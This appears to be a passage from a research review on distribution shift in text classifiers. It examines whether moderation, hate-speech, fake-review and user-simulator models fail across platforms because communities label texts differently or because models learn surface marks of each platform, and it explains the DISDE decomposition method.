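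In *MoMoE*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tried to use several communities' standards at once. They trained one model on each of seven subreddits and tested the combined system on 30 others. For each new comment, the system estimated which of the seven subreddits the comment most resembled and gave more weight to the models trained on them. It then either added the weighted votes or took a simple majority. A second version replaced the seven models with five, each trained on a type of violation, such as incivility or spam.

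The team measured success with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged comments that moderators had removed) and recall (the share of removed comments that the model flagged). The best group of community models scored 0.72, and the best group of violation models scored 0.67. A single model trained on all seven subreddits scored 0.66, and two versions of GPT-4o scored 0.52 and 0.57 without further training.

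The margins are less impressive than they look, because a program that flagged every comment would score 0.67 if half the test comments were removals, as in SLM-Mod. The study also has no models trained on the 30 target subreddits, so it can't show how much performance was lost in the transfer.

With Llama as the underlying model, scores varied more across forums for the community group than for the violation group. The community group ranged from 0.45 on r/hillaryclinton to 0.78 on r/Overwatch, a video game forum, while the violation group stayed between 0.58 and 0.69. Goyal and colleagues suggested that community models help when the new forum resembles one they were trained on, and that many communities object to the same broad kinds of misconduct. Adding more community models to the vote generally raised the score, which also suggests some overlap, since models from other communities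 would not help if each community's standards were entirely its own.

SLM-Mod and MoMoE tested models from 2024, so their results are out of date as a measure of what AI can do. Newer models would probably score higher in every community. It is harder to guess whether the gap between communities would shrink, because a better model could learn more both about what moderators have in common and about how they differ.

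### Standards that the rules leave out

If written rules reveal little about what moderators remove, researchers have to infer the standards from the removals. In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model on each subreddit's removals and designed it so that they could identify those standards afterwards. During training, the model scored a random run of words from each comment separately from the rest, then added the two scores to predict whether moderators had removed the comment. Because the model was trained on fragments, the researchers could later give it a single phrase and get a probability of removal.

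To build a list of phrases, they sampled 1,000 comments from each of 60 subreddits, found the passages the models scored highest, and extracted phrases of one to nine words. They then ran every subreddit's model on the same list. The table shows some of the probabilities.

| Phrase | r/politics | r/history | r/Games | Average of all subreddits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| do you speak english | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
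| Russian | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Trump | 0.58 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Tesla | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.49 |

Users of r/politics often accused each other of being Russian spies, which explains the first two rows. Moderators of r/Games seem to have been especially strict about staying on topic, and even place names such as "Utah" got high scores there. On r/fantasyfootball, phrases like "should I use" predicted removal, probably because a rule bans separate threads about a user's own team.

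This evidence comes closest in this section to showing conditional shift, because the text stays the same and only the community changes. But Kim and colleagues picked these examples for their large differences, and the scores reflect what the models learned, which may not be what the moderators intended. With the help of chatbots, they also wrote 50 harmless comments containing the word "mod", short for moderator. Sixteen of the 60 models flagged all 50. Moderators in some subreddits had removed more than 90% of comments with that word, so the models may have learned a strict local norm against it. They may also have failed to distinguish mentioning moderators from insulting them.

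Local training helped more here than in VASTU. BERT models trained on individual subreddits had an average AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.80 for a model trained on pooled data. Part of that difference may come from the set-up. The pooled model was trained on 60 subreddits but tested on 97, so it had not been trained on many of the test subreddits, and the comparison is partly a transfer test. Both scores may also be too high. The removed comments came from a live feed that ran from May 2016 to March 2017, while the surviving ones came from archives for October and November 2016, so a model could have separated some of them by the topics people were discussing at the time.

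The agreement between these studies is weaker support than it seems, because SLM-Mod, MoMoE and Kim and colleagues all used the same collection of removed comments, and VASTU covers the same months.

### Approval after accounting for reputation and timing

Votes depend on the author and the timing as well as the text. A well-known user who posts at a busy hour will probably get more votes than a newcomer who posts the same thing at a quiet one. If communities differ in who posts and when, a model's results could reflect those differences rather than differences in taste.

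Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Language of Approval*, tried to isolate the effect of wording. They used 11 million posts from 100 subreddits between May and September 2020. They counted a post as successful if its score was in the top quarter for its subreddit that month, and compared it with posts from the bottom half in the same subreddit on the same day. They estimated how likely each post was to succeed regardless of its wording, based on the age of the author's account and the author's record from the first two weeks, including past scores and removals. They then grouped posts with similar chances and estimated how much each language feature changed the odds of success, adjusting for date and hour.

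Posts that invited a broad discussion did better than narrow requests for help, with 43% higher odds of success for each standard deviation along that scale. A one standard deviation increase in readability raised the odds by 40%, and the same increase in the share of questions lowered them by about 30%. Toxicity lowered the odds by 5%. In VASTU, which looked at comments rather than posts and made no such adjustments, toxic comments did slightly better than others.

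These estimates hold only if no unmeasured factor affects both the wording and the votes. Pictures are an obvious problem, because a post with a striking image may need few words and still attract many votes.

The effects are also averages over all 100 subreddits, so they support the idea of a portable signal at least as much as the idea that communities differ. The evidence that communities differ comes from a second part of the study, in which Goyal and colleagues used the same kinds of features to predict which posts would succeed. A pooled model had an AUROC of 0.654, while local models averaged 0.726.

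The local model beat the pooled one by as much as 0.23 on some subreddits and lost by as much as 0.17 on others. The largest gains were in forums such as r/pcmasterrace, which covers PC gaming, and r/nosleep, which publishes horror stories. The largest losses were mostly in forums for memes and pictures, where the text of a post has less to do with its success. The team found that the language of the ten subreddits with the largest gains was about 50% further from the Reddit average than that of the ten with the largest losses. This is suggestive at best, because the comparison covers only 20 subreddits, all chosen for their extreme results. It fits the idea that some communities have their own standards while others are close to the general taste of the site.

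Again, the written rules were little help. The team read the rules of five subreddits where local models did especially well. Most covered civility, formatting and what users must not post. None recommended comparisons, specific numbers or talk about future plans, although posts with these features tended to do better. Comparing two communities' rules would therefore miss much of what their members reward.

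### What a community's name adds

If communities have different standards, a model should judge answers better when it is given the community's name. Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) tested this in *COMPO* with about 1.4 million pairs of answers from 187 subreddits, grouped into science, finance, history, politics, and gender and sexuality. To reduce the advantage of early answers, they counted an answer as preferred only if it was posted later than the other and still got at least twice as many upvotes. For each group, they trained preference models based on Meta's Llama 2, with and without the subreddit's name.

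Adding the forum's name raised accuracy by 0.1 percentage points in science, 0.3 in finance, 0.8 in politics, 1.1 in history and 1.2 in gender and sexuality. All the models had accuracies between 63% and 67%, so nearly everything they had learned worked without the name. The finance group includes forums for investors, people on low incomes and people who want to retire early, yet giving the model the name of the forum that had voted made almost no difference.

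A question often shows which subreddit it comes from, so the small gains from adding the subreddit's name don't necessarily mean that the communities agree. For example, a question about how to retire at 40 probably doesn't come from a forum about poverty. In a separate test of models that write answers, Kumar and colleagues found that the name helped less when a classifier could guess the subreddit from the question.

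In that test the name mattered more. GPT-4, acting as judge, predicted that answers from a model given the subreddit's name would get more upvotes than answers from a model without it in 55% to 62% of cases, depending on the group. Answers from a model given the wrong name beat answers from a model given the right one only 41% to 48% of the time. Human raters chose the model with the name 46.5% of the time and the model without it 37.1%, and the rest were ties. But the judges had to guess what each community would upvote, and only 13% of the human raters used the subreddit every day, so their choices may partly reflect outsiders' ideas of how conservatives or historians talk.

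In VASTU, Goyal and colleagues compared how much models improved when given the subreddit's name and description with how much they improved when also given the parent comment (the one being replied to). The table shows AUROC for three models that were only prompted, followed by two small models that the team trained on the task.

| Model | Comment only | With community | With community and parent comment |
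|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 (trained) | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 (trained) | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The best prompted result was 0.62, well below the 0.74 of the local ModernBERT models. Models given basic prompts also missed more than 80% of the comments that communities had strongly approved. The team read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes and found that it often rejected short jokes, swearing and references that only regulars would understand. It also overrated comments on r/AskHistorians that sounded authoritative but were wrong. Goyal and colleagues concluded that prompting can't replace training on a community's own data.

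The prompted models may have lacked information rather than skill. The trained models had seen thousands of examples of what people upvoted, while the prompted ones had at most three, plus a short description. A person who had never visited r/2007scape, a forum about an old online game, would probably also fail to recognise its jokes.

The way the team asked the question also lowered the prompted models' scores. The basic prompt asked whether a comment was in the top 5% of its community, but half of the test comments were. A model that took the question literally would answer "no" most of the time, which may explain why the models missed many of the approved comments. The prompted models also gave only yes-or-no answers. For such answers, AUROC is the average of the share of approved comments that the model accepts and the share of other comments that it rejects. A model that accepts 20%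 of the approved comments and rejects 96% of the rest scores 0.58, even if it could have ranked the comments much better. The small trained models gave yes-or-no answers too, but they had learned from examples that were evenly split between approved and other comments.

Other results also suggest that information matters. When Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether moderators would delete a comment, its AUROC was 0.59 without the subreddit's name and 0.72 with it. Apparently the model had already learned something about these communities that it could use once the prompt named the subreddit. The AUROC fell to 0.63 when the researchers added the official rules, but they also changed the question from whether moderators would delete the comment to whether the rules prohibited it. A model can answer the second question correctly and still get the first one wrong, because moderators don't always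 follow their rules.

The objection therefore weakens the claim that prompted models can't learn local standards. It has less force against the claim that local standards exist, because a model that needs the community's name to predict a removal is using something specific to that community. Adding the parent comment raised the trained models' scores by about 0.05, far more than adding the name did, but the parent comment mostly provides context that any reader would need to understand the conversation, whatever the community's standards.

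A fairer comparison would give a prompted model a few hundred labelled comments from the community and ask it for probabilities. VASTU used at most three examples and SLM-Mod at most four. In SLM-Mod, the examples improved one older model, Cohere's Command R+, by more than 4 points in most cases, but they helped GPT-4o only slightly and sometimes made it worse. SLM-Mod chose its examples at random, and four random comments may reveal very little about what a community's moderators want.

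## The case that models pick up surface marks of a platform

A model can fail to transfer between two platforms even when their users would agree on which posts are hateful. Most hateful posts might attack immigrants on one site and women on another. A model trained on the first site can score well there by treating any mention of immigrants as a warning sign. On the second site, it will flag harmless news about border policy and miss abuse of women.

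Ordinary training does nothing to discourage such shortcuts. It favours any feature that predicts the label, and a word, a layout or a common topic is often easier to learn than the meaning of a post. The shortcut also works on new posts from the same platform, so a high score on them doesn't show whether the model relies on it. For the same reason, training on more data from that platform won't help much. If shortcuts explain most failed transfers, a large transfer gap is mainly a fault in the model, and better training could reduce it even if the communities never changed their standards.

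### Hate speech and its usual targets

*Causality Guided Disentanglement for Cross-Platform Hate Speech Detection* (Sheth, Moraffah and colleagues, 2024) presents a detector built on this idea. Its design starts from a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In this graph, the platform influences whom hateful posts target. The target and the core hateful content together produce the text, but only the core content determines whether the post counts as hateful. If the graph is right, a model that ignores the target should work on any platform.

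The CATCH system splits its numerical summary of each post into two parts. One part is trained to identify the target from eight categories, such as race, religion and gender, and the other is trained to predict whether the post is hateful. The system must also reconstruct the post from both parts together, which prevents it from discarding the target information. It uses only the second part to classify the post as hateful or not.

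In an earlier system, *PEACE*, the same group (Sheth, Kumarage and colleagues, 2023) took a simpler approach. They chose two cues, sentiment and aggression, that they expected to indicate hate on every platform. For each cue, PEACE uses an existing model to find the words that matter most, and it gives those words more weight when detecting hate. The two models stay fixed while the rest of the system trains, so they can't learn patterns specific to the source platform.

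The 2024 study trained each system on posts from one platform (Gab, Reddit, Twitter or YouTube) and tested it on all four. The systems included HateBERT, a language model with extra training on about 1.5 million Reddit messages from communities the site had suspended. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful posts and for other posts. The table averages the four tests on the training platform separately from the twelve on other platforms.

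| Model | Same platform | Other platforms |
|---|---|---|
| HateBERT | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| PEACE | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| CATCH | 0.81 | 0.66 |

CATCH beat HateBERT in 11 of the 12 transfers but lost to it on all four training platforms. This pattern is expected if models pick up surface marks, since a model that stops using a shortcut specific to its training platform should do worse there and better elsewhere. The PEACE paper, which used five datasets, reports a weaker version of the same pattern. HateBERT averaged 0.88 on the training platform and 0.64 elsewhere, while PEACE averaged 0.87 and 0.70.

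The improvement is smaller than it looks. CATCH's score still fell by 0.15 when it was tested on another platform. HateBERT's fell by 0.28, but more than half of the difference between the two drops arises because CATCH scored lower than HateBERT on the training platform.

Some of the remaining drop may come from differences in the share of hateful posts rather than from cues. In the 2024 study, 75.5% of the Gab posts were hateful, compared with 26.5% of the Twitter posts, so a model trained on Gab may flag too many tweets. That would lower its macro F1 even if its AUROC did not fall. The Gab dataset in the PEACE paper was only 24.2% hateful, so the 75.5% figure probably reflects how researchers collected and labelled the posts more than what Gab is like. These experiments therefore partly measure transfer between datasets.

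One experiment in the PEACE paper changed the target of hate but kept the platform the same. Sheth and colleagues trained PEACE on Facebook comments about migrants and tested it on comments about LGBTQ people, where it scored 0.78. In the other direction it scored 0.72. Trained and tested on the whole Facebook dataset, it scored 0.78, while versions trained on the other four datasets averaged only 0.60 on Facebook. Changing the target therefore lowered scores much less than changing the dataset. The paper's causal graph lets the platform affect only the target, so it seems to omit much of what lowers scores between datasets. The missing causes may include differences in writing style and in what annotators counted as hate.

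### Whether sentiment and aggression are stable

Removing the sentiment cue, the aggression cue, or both lowered PEACE's scores on other platforms by 5% to 13%, and aggression was usually the more useful cue. But a cue that helps on average can still work much better on some platforms than on others.

Differences in moderation are a good reason to expect aggression to be a platform-specific cue for hate. Sheth and colleagues themselves point out that strict rules may push users to express hate subtly, for example through sarcasm, while lenient platforms see more explicit language. If so, aggression should predict hate well on a lenient platform and poorly on a strict one, where moderators have removed the open threats and the remaining hate is polite or indirect.

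Their error analysis fits this, since PEACE models trained on other platforms made more mistakes on offensive Facebook comments than on violent ones. The violent comments included direct calls to shoot or bomb people, while the offensive ones were often implicit, such as a remark that migrants are mostly young men who should be fighting for their own country. The researchers concluded that sentiment and aggression are weaker guides when hate is implicit.

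The evidence that CATCH found something stable is also indirect. Sheth and colleagues plotted its representations of posts from the four platforms and saw more overlap than with the other systems. Overlap means that posts from different platforms have similar representations, but stability requires that such posts have the same label on every platform, which overlap doesn't show. A more direct check would measure, on each platform separately, how much the chance of a hateful label rises with aggression.

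The 2024 study also tested two general language models, GPT-4 and Falcon. Each received a few hateful and harmless examples from a platform and had to say whether new posts were hateful. GPT-4 scored between 0.63 and 0.67 on all four platforms, while CATCH's averages on platforms it had not trained on ranged from 0.61 to 0.71. Falcon scored between 0.42 and 0.58. A model that had not learned one platform's shortcuts would be expected to score evenly across platforms, as GPT-4 did, but GPT-4's prompts included examples from the platform under test, and CATCH had none. GPT-4 and Falcon date from 2023, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

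### Fake reviews and the people who write them

Fake reviews are an older case, in which the cue changed with the writer's incentive. In 2011, Ott and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, $1 per review to write 400 favourable reviews of 20 Chicago hotels. The workers had to imagine that they worked in the hotel's marketing department. The researchers treated 400 five-star TripAdvisor reviews of the same hotels as genuine. A classifier that used single words and pairs of adjacent words told the two sets apart with 89.6% accuracy.

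In *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues (2013) tried the same method on Yelp, which filters out suspicious reviews but still lets the public read them. They treated the filtered reviews as fake and reached 67.8% accuracy on restaurants. They then matched the 2011 set-up as closely as they could by using only popular Chicago hotels and reviews with four or five stars. Accuracy was 67.6%, compared with 88.8% when they repeated the 2011 experiment.

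A model trained on the 2011 data did even worse when tested on Yelp reviews of the same 20 hotels. It was right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Replacing the TripAdvisor reviews in the training data with unfiltered Yelp reviews raised accuracy only to about 55%. In all these tests, the model caught at most 36% of the reviews that Yelp had filtered.

Mukherjee and colleagues compared how often each word appeared in fake and genuine reviews. The difference was about twice as large in the crowdworker data as in the Yelp data. They suggested that the workers wrote poor fakes because they knew little about the hotels and had only a dollar to gain. People who write fake reviews for a business on Yelp know it better and stand to gain from sounding convincing. Their reviews mostly used the same words as genuine ones, but overused a few, such as "us", "price" and "comfort".

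Signs that a fake review was written carelessly for $1 may matter less now that AI can write the reviews. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), people asked to tell real product reviews from AI-written ones were right 50.8% of the time and judged 64.2% of the fakes to be real.

One weakness of the Yelp result is that the labels come from Yelp's own filter, which hides reviews it considers unreliable, unhelpful or solicited by the business, as well as suspected fakes. A filtered review may therefore be honest. *Reviews in motion* (Amos, Maio and Mittal, 2022) returned to the businesses in the 2013 study eight years later and found that up to 8.69% of the reviews had moved between Yelp's recommended and not recommended lists. That rate is too low to explain a fall of more than 20 points in accuracy by itself, but the labels of reviews that stayed on the same list can also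 be wrong.

Mukherjee and colleagues got their best result, 86% accuracy, by using five facts about each reviewer's habits, such as how many reviews the person had posted in a single day and how similar the person's reviews were to one another. They took this as a sign that Yelp's filter looks at behaviour. If it does, the 86% measures how well the model copies the filter, and we still don't know how well it spots lies.

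#### An experiment that separates lying from origin

In the 2011 data, the fake reviews came from Mechanical Turk and the genuine ones from TripAdvisor, so a classifier could have scored well by learning which website a review came from. *Confounds and Overestimations in Fake Review Detection* (Soldner, Kleinberg and Johnson, 2021) describes an experiment to measure how much this matters. Smartphone owners recruited through Prolific, a site for finding research participants, wrote either true or false reviews of their own phones. Other participants wrote false reviews of phones they didn't own. The researchers also collected Amazon reviews by verified buyers, which they treated as true and matched by phone and star rating where possible. The table shows the percentage of reviews a classifier labelled correctly.

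| True reviews | Fake reviews | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners on Prolific | Owners on Prolific | 60 | 70 |
| Owners on Prolific | Non-owners on Prolific | 66 | 74 |
| Buyers on Amazon | Owners on Prolific | 87 | 84 |
| Buyers on Amazon | Non-owners on Prolific | 88 | 88 |

The classifier was only moderately good at telling truthful reviews from fake ones when both came from the same platform, but it looked excellent when they came from different platforms. It did almost as well at telling truthful Prolific reviews from Amazon reviews, a comparison that involved no deliberate lies. The words "smartphone" and "camera" were more common in truthful positive reviews from Prolific than in those from Amazon, and they became signs of a fake when the truthful and fake reviews came from different platforms.

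This is the best evidence in this section that models pick up surface marks, because the researchers controlled who wrote what and changed one thing at a time. It also offers a simple explanation for the failed transfer to Yelp: a model that had learned to recognise Mechanical Turk workers would find none there and classify most reviews as genuine. One weakness is that some of the Amazon reviews may have been fake, since sellers can get around the verified-purchase label.

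### Guessing which dataset a text came from

If platforms leave marks in text, a classifier should be able to identify which platform a text came from. This test, called *dataset classification*, began with images. In 2011, Torralba and Efros showed that a program could often identify which research collection a photograph came from, even though each collection was supposed to represent the visual world in general.

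Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, ran the test on seven datasets of conversations between people and chatbots. The people had different reasons to take part. The two WildChat releases record people who accepted data collection in return for free access to a chatbot. LMSYS-Chat-1M and Arena come mainly from visitors to Chatbot Arena. ShareGPT and ShareChat contain conversations that users chose to make public. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic paid crowdworkers to follow instructions, which sometimes included trying to provoke harmful answers.

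The researchers took 50,000 English conversations from each dataset, hid the chatbot's replies and deleted obvious markers, such as the tags that replace personal names in some datasets. A fixed language model, Qwen2.5-7B, turned each conversation into a list of numbers, and a simple classifier learned to identify the source from those numbers. It was right 53.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% for random guessing among the seven sources. It correctly identified 86% of the HH-RLHF conversations but only 26% of those in the larger WildChat release, which it often confused with the smaller release.

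Suh and Chang varied the classifier's input to see which information affected accuracy, using a three-way version of the task where guessing gives 33.3%. Accuracy was 72.5% with the standard input, 68.8% with only the user's first message, and 94.2% when the chatbot's replies were visible. The number of turns and words alone gave 38.8%, so length explains very little of the classifier's accuracy.

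Topic also explains little of the classifier's accuracy. The team used another language model to label what users wanted, what they were talking about and how they followed up. For each of three pairs of datasets, they selected conversations so that both datasets had the same mix of labels and matching average lengths. A new classifier trained on these conversations was 75% to 83% accurate, only 3.0 to 6.0 percentage points lower than before.

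But the remaining differences aren't necessarily superficial. The topic labels had only nine broad categories, so "technology" could mean Python errors in one dataset and phone repairs in another. The datasets also differ in more than their platforms. The classifier told LMSYS-Chat-1M and Arena apart 77.4% of the time, although both come largely from Chatbot Arena. Part of the reason may be that LMSYS-Chat-1M dates from 2023 and Arena from 2025, but Suh and Chang say their study doesn't isolate causes such as incentives, recruitment and time.

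### Does separability predict the transfer gap?

In the second half of the study, Suh and Chang examined how these differences affect *user models*, which write the human side of a conversation so that developers can test a chatbot on simulated people. They trained one model on each of the seven datasets, with the same number of conversations each time, and tested every model on all seven.

For each pair of datasets, A and B, they calculated a transfer gap in both directions and took the average:

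gap(A, B) = ½ × [(L(A→B) − L(B→B)) + (L(B→A) − L(A→A))]

L(A→B) is the average loss of a model trained on dataset A when it predicts the words of users in dataset B. The loss is higher when the model gives a lower probability to the words users actually wrote. On every dataset, the model trained on that dataset had the lowest loss.

Pairs of datasets that the classifier could tell apart more easily had larger gaps. Across the 21 pairs, the correlation between classification accuracy and the gap was 0.80 for user models based on Llama and 0.86 for those based on Qwen. The classifier was 62.8% accurate on the two WildChat releases, which have a gap of about 0.04 in the Qwen results. It was 97.1% accurate on ShareGPT and HH-RLHF, which have a gap of about 0.15. Researchers can therefore use a classifier that takes little compute to identify likely poor transfer before they train a user model.

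The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 21 pairs come from only seven datasets, and HH-RLHF, which is unlike all the others, appears in six of the pairs. Some pairs also don't fit the pattern. The classifier separated the smaller WildChat release from ShareGPT more easily than LMSYS-Chat-1M from Arena (86.2% against 77.4%), but the gap for the WildChat pair is only about half as large.

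A bigger problem is that a user model has to reproduce how people write, so any difference in wording between two datasets adds directly to its loss. It would be strange if separability and the gap were unrelated. The same need not hold for a model that predicts votes, removals or stock returns, because two forums could differ completely in slang that has no connection to the label.

User models, though, do pick up these marks. Suh and Chang took pairs of user models trained on different datasets, gave them the same goals, and had them talk to the same chatbot. A classifier trained only on real conversations then identified which dataset a user model had learned from with 59% to 75% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

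The dataset used to build a simulated user affects how good a chatbot appears to be. In one test, the simulated user revealed a mathematics problem over several short messages. A Qwen chatbot with 14 billion parameters solved 9.6% of the problems when the user model came from the smaller WildChat release and 26.8% when it came from ShareChat. Qwen and a smaller Llama chatbot were practically tied with the WildChat user (9.6% and 10.0%), but Qwen was well ahead with the ShareGPT user (24.8% and 14.4%). A developer who tested with only one simulated user could easily draw the wrong conclusion about which chatbot is better.

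### Testing whether a model uses a mark

Dataset classification shows that a text contains information about its source, but not that a model trained for another purpose uses it. That information often doesn't help a model trained on a single platform. If every article on a site ends with the same disclaimer, the disclaimer identifies the site but can't help a model tell good articles from bad ones. A feature can serve as a shortcut only if it varies within the training data and correlates with the label, as "smartphone" did in the mixed review data.

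To find out whether a model uses a mark, researchers can change the mark and leave the rest of the text alone. They might delete the flair from a Reddit post, or swap one target group for another in a hateful comment. They then run the same trained model on the original and edited texts from both platforms and compare how its performance changes on each platform.

| Source performance | Target performance | Most likely explanation |
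|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rises | The model used the mark, which misled it on the target |
| Falls | Stays the same | The model used the mark, which was absent or uninformative on the target |
| Falls | Falls | The model used the mark, and it was useful on both platforms |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The model didn't use the mark, or got the same information elsewhere |

If editing a mark leaves source performance unchanged, the model probably didn't depend on that mark as a shortcut. The comparison between CATCH and HateBERT resembles the first row of the table, but the two systems differ in many other ways, so it is weaker evidence than editing one model's input would be.

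Researchers who delete a mark to test whether a model relies on it have to keep the model fixed. If they train a new model on the edited text, they learn whether other features can replace the mark, but not whether the original model relied on it. They also need a control edit, such as deleting the same number of random words, because any damage to a text may lower accuracy.

Soldner and colleagues' data would allow an especially clear test. Researchers could take the classifier trained on true reviews from Amazon and fake ones from Prolific, and run it on true and fake reviews that all came from Prolific. If the classifier had mainly learned to recognise the source, it would label nearly all of them fake.

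Some marks, such as tone or sentence rhythm, are too diffuse to delete one at a time. Rewriting every text in a neutral style can remove many of them at once, but this is hard to do well. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) tested this approach on C4 and FineWeb, two large collections of web pages for training language models. A classifier could tell which collection an original text came from 87.4% of the time. After GPT-4o-mini rewrote the texts, newly trained classifiers were still 83.2% accurate on a sentence-by-sentence rewrite and 79.5% accurate on a freer one. Accuracy fell to 66.0% only when the instructions also told the model to avoid unnecessary formatting.

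A rewritten text may therefore still contain plenty of information about its source, and researchers should check it with a platform classifier before they call it neutral. Rewriting can also remove something the right answer depends on. A joke may stop being funny, or a careful argument may lose a qualification, and a drop in accuracy would then not show that the model had relied on surface marks. Annotators could relabel a sample of the rewritten texts to show whether the right answer had changed.

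Evidence that a model relies on a particular word doesn't show that the model is mistaken. Some of Kim and colleagues' models of Reddit removals flagged every harmless comment containing the word "mod". They evidently used the word, but they may have correctly learned a local rule. To find out, researchers could replace the word and show the edited comments to both the model and the moderators. If the edit changes the model's decision but not the moderators', the model has learned a shortcut.

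## Do the texts differ, or do the same texts get different labels?

A model trained on Seeking Alpha may make more mistakes on WallStreetBets because of covariate shift (unfamiliar posts), conditional shift (different judgements of similar posts) or both. Training on a wider range of texts should help with unfamiliar posts, but learning different judgements requires labels from WallStreetBets. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) proposes a method called DISDE ("distribution shift decomposition") to estimate how much each kind of shift adds to a model's error.

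### Splitting a rise in error into three parts

Researchers can compare two platforms' labels only on texts that could plausibly have appeared on either. If Seeking Alpha has never published anything like a WallStreetBets meme, researchers can't tell from its archive how its editors would have judged one.

DISDE therefore uses a *shared distribution*, an imaginary mix of texts that gives the most weight to those common on both platforms. If a text x appears with frequency p(x) on the source and q(x) on the target, its share of the mix is proportional to

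p(x) × q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

A text that never appears on one of the platforms gets no weight at all.

Let P stand for the source, Q for the target and S for the shared mix, and let e(texts, labels) be the model's average error on one set of texts with one platform's labels. For example, e(S, P) is the error on shared texts with source labels. The total rise in error is then

e(Q, Q) − e(P, P) = [e(S, P) − e(P, P)] + [e(S, Q) − e(S, P)] + [e(Q, Q) − e(S, Q)]

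The intermediate errors cancel, so the three parts always add up to the total. The table shows an invented example in which the model's error rises by 15 points.

| Texts | Labels | Error | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Source | 20% | |
| Shared | Source | 22% | 2 |
| Shared | Target | 31% | 9 |
| Target | Target | 35% | 4 |

The model loses 2 points because the shared texts are harder than typical source texts, and 4 because the target has texts that are rare or missing on the source. These 6 points come from covariate shift. The other 9 come from conditional shift, because only the labels change between the second and third rows.

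Researchers can approximate the imaginary mix with a platform classifier. They train it on equal numbers of texts from both platforms, without the labels, and the classifier estimates the probability, π, that each new text came from the target platform. The researchers then weight each source text in proportion to π and each target text in proportion to 1 − π. A Seeking Alpha article that reads like a WallStreetBets post therefore gets a large weight, while a typical one gets very little.

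Suppose that 75% of the source texts in the example are typical of the source, with a π of 0.05 and an error of 19%. The other 25% could easily have come from either platform, and have a π of 0.45 and an error of 23%. The ordinary average error is 20%. The weighted average is

(0.75 × 0.05 × 19% + 0.25 × 0.45 × 23%) / (0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.45) = 22%

The same calculation on target texts, with weights of 1 − π and the target's labels, gives the 31%. It requires enough labelled target texts to measure the model's error, which is usually far fewer than training a new model would take.

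The 9 points measure the change in this model's error, which can be much smaller than the disagreement between the platforms. With two possible labels, a changed label makes a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right, and these changes partly cancel in the total error. If each platform labels a given text consistently, the platforms could disagree on anywhere from 9% to 53% of the shared texts. They could also disagree when the middle term is near zero.

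### Tests on census data and satellite images

Cai and colleagues tested the method on cases where they knew the cause. In one, they trained a model on US census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person had a job. It was right 70% of the time there but 61% in Maryland. They had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and tends to be higher in Maryland. DISDE attributed 0.8 points of the drop to harder examples, 6.3 to conditional shift and 1.4 to unfamiliar people, with standard errors of roughly a point. A new West Virginia model that included education was right 70% of the time in Maryland.

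In another test, they trained the model only on people aged 25 or under and ran it on the general population. Its error rose by about 17 points, and the term for unfamiliar examples accounted for nearly all of the increase, as expected. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

The researchers also used DISDE to find out why DANN, a popular method for handling covariate shift, had failed on satellite photographs. DANN trains a model so that its internal features look alike on the source and the target. With ordinary training, covariate shift accounted for 7.4 points of the drop and conditional shift for almost none. With DANN, covariate shift accounted for only 1.7 points, but conditional shift accounted for 5.3, and the model did no better on the target photographs.

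One piece of evidence for CATCH, the hate-speech detector, is that its representations of posts from different platforms overlapped. The DANN result is a reason to doubt this evidence, because features that leave out where a post came from can also leave out information the model needs to label it correctly. However, none of these tests used text, and forum posts can differ in far more ways than census records.

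### When the platforms share few texts

DISDE works poorly when the classifier can almost always tell the platforms apart. For example, if 9,900 of 10,000 source posts have a weight of 0.001 and the other 100 have a weight of 0.5, the weighted average is about as precise as an ordinary average over 143 posts, by a standard formula for effective sample size. The 100 posts may also be unusual, such as a WallStreetBets user's imitation of an analyst's report, so their labels may not be representative of the rest of the forum. If the platforms have no texts in common, the decomposition isn't valid.

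This could easily happen with real platforms, since a simple classifier can separate some pairs of conversation datasets with 97% accuracy. Researchers can first remove text that obviously reveals the platform, such as flairs and disclaimers, or compare texts by a few features instead of their full wording. But if they match posts only on topic and length, the middle term will also include differences in quality between matched posts.

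Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, uses two classifiers to predict which platform a post came from. One gets only the text, and the other gets the text and its label. If the label improves the predictions, the platforms must label similar texts differently. Oda measures this difference as the first classifier's average loss minus the second's, so losses of 0.40 and 0.35 give 0.05.

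The result can't exceed the loss of an ideal text-only classifier, because an ideal second classifier's loss can't fall below zero. If the text alone nearly always reveals the platform, the text-only loss is close to zero and adding the label can barely reduce it. Oda therefore treats a small result on highly separable data as inconclusive.

Oda also found that swapping models between two datasets can make their labelling standards look different when they are the same. In one simulation, the labelling rule never changed, but a score based on swapped models rose from 0.001 to 0.346 as the inputs became less alike. The two-classifier measure stayed within 0.002 of zero. A large transfer gap alone is therefore weak evidence that two communities disagree.

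DISDE also needs a measure that averages over individual texts, such as the error rate or the Brier score, so it can't directly split a fall in F1 or AUROC, which many of the hate-speech and moderation studies report. An overall average can also hide a large change in one group of posts. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents a later method that looks for subgroups in which either kind of shift has caused an unusually large drop in performance.

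### Causes that the text leaves out

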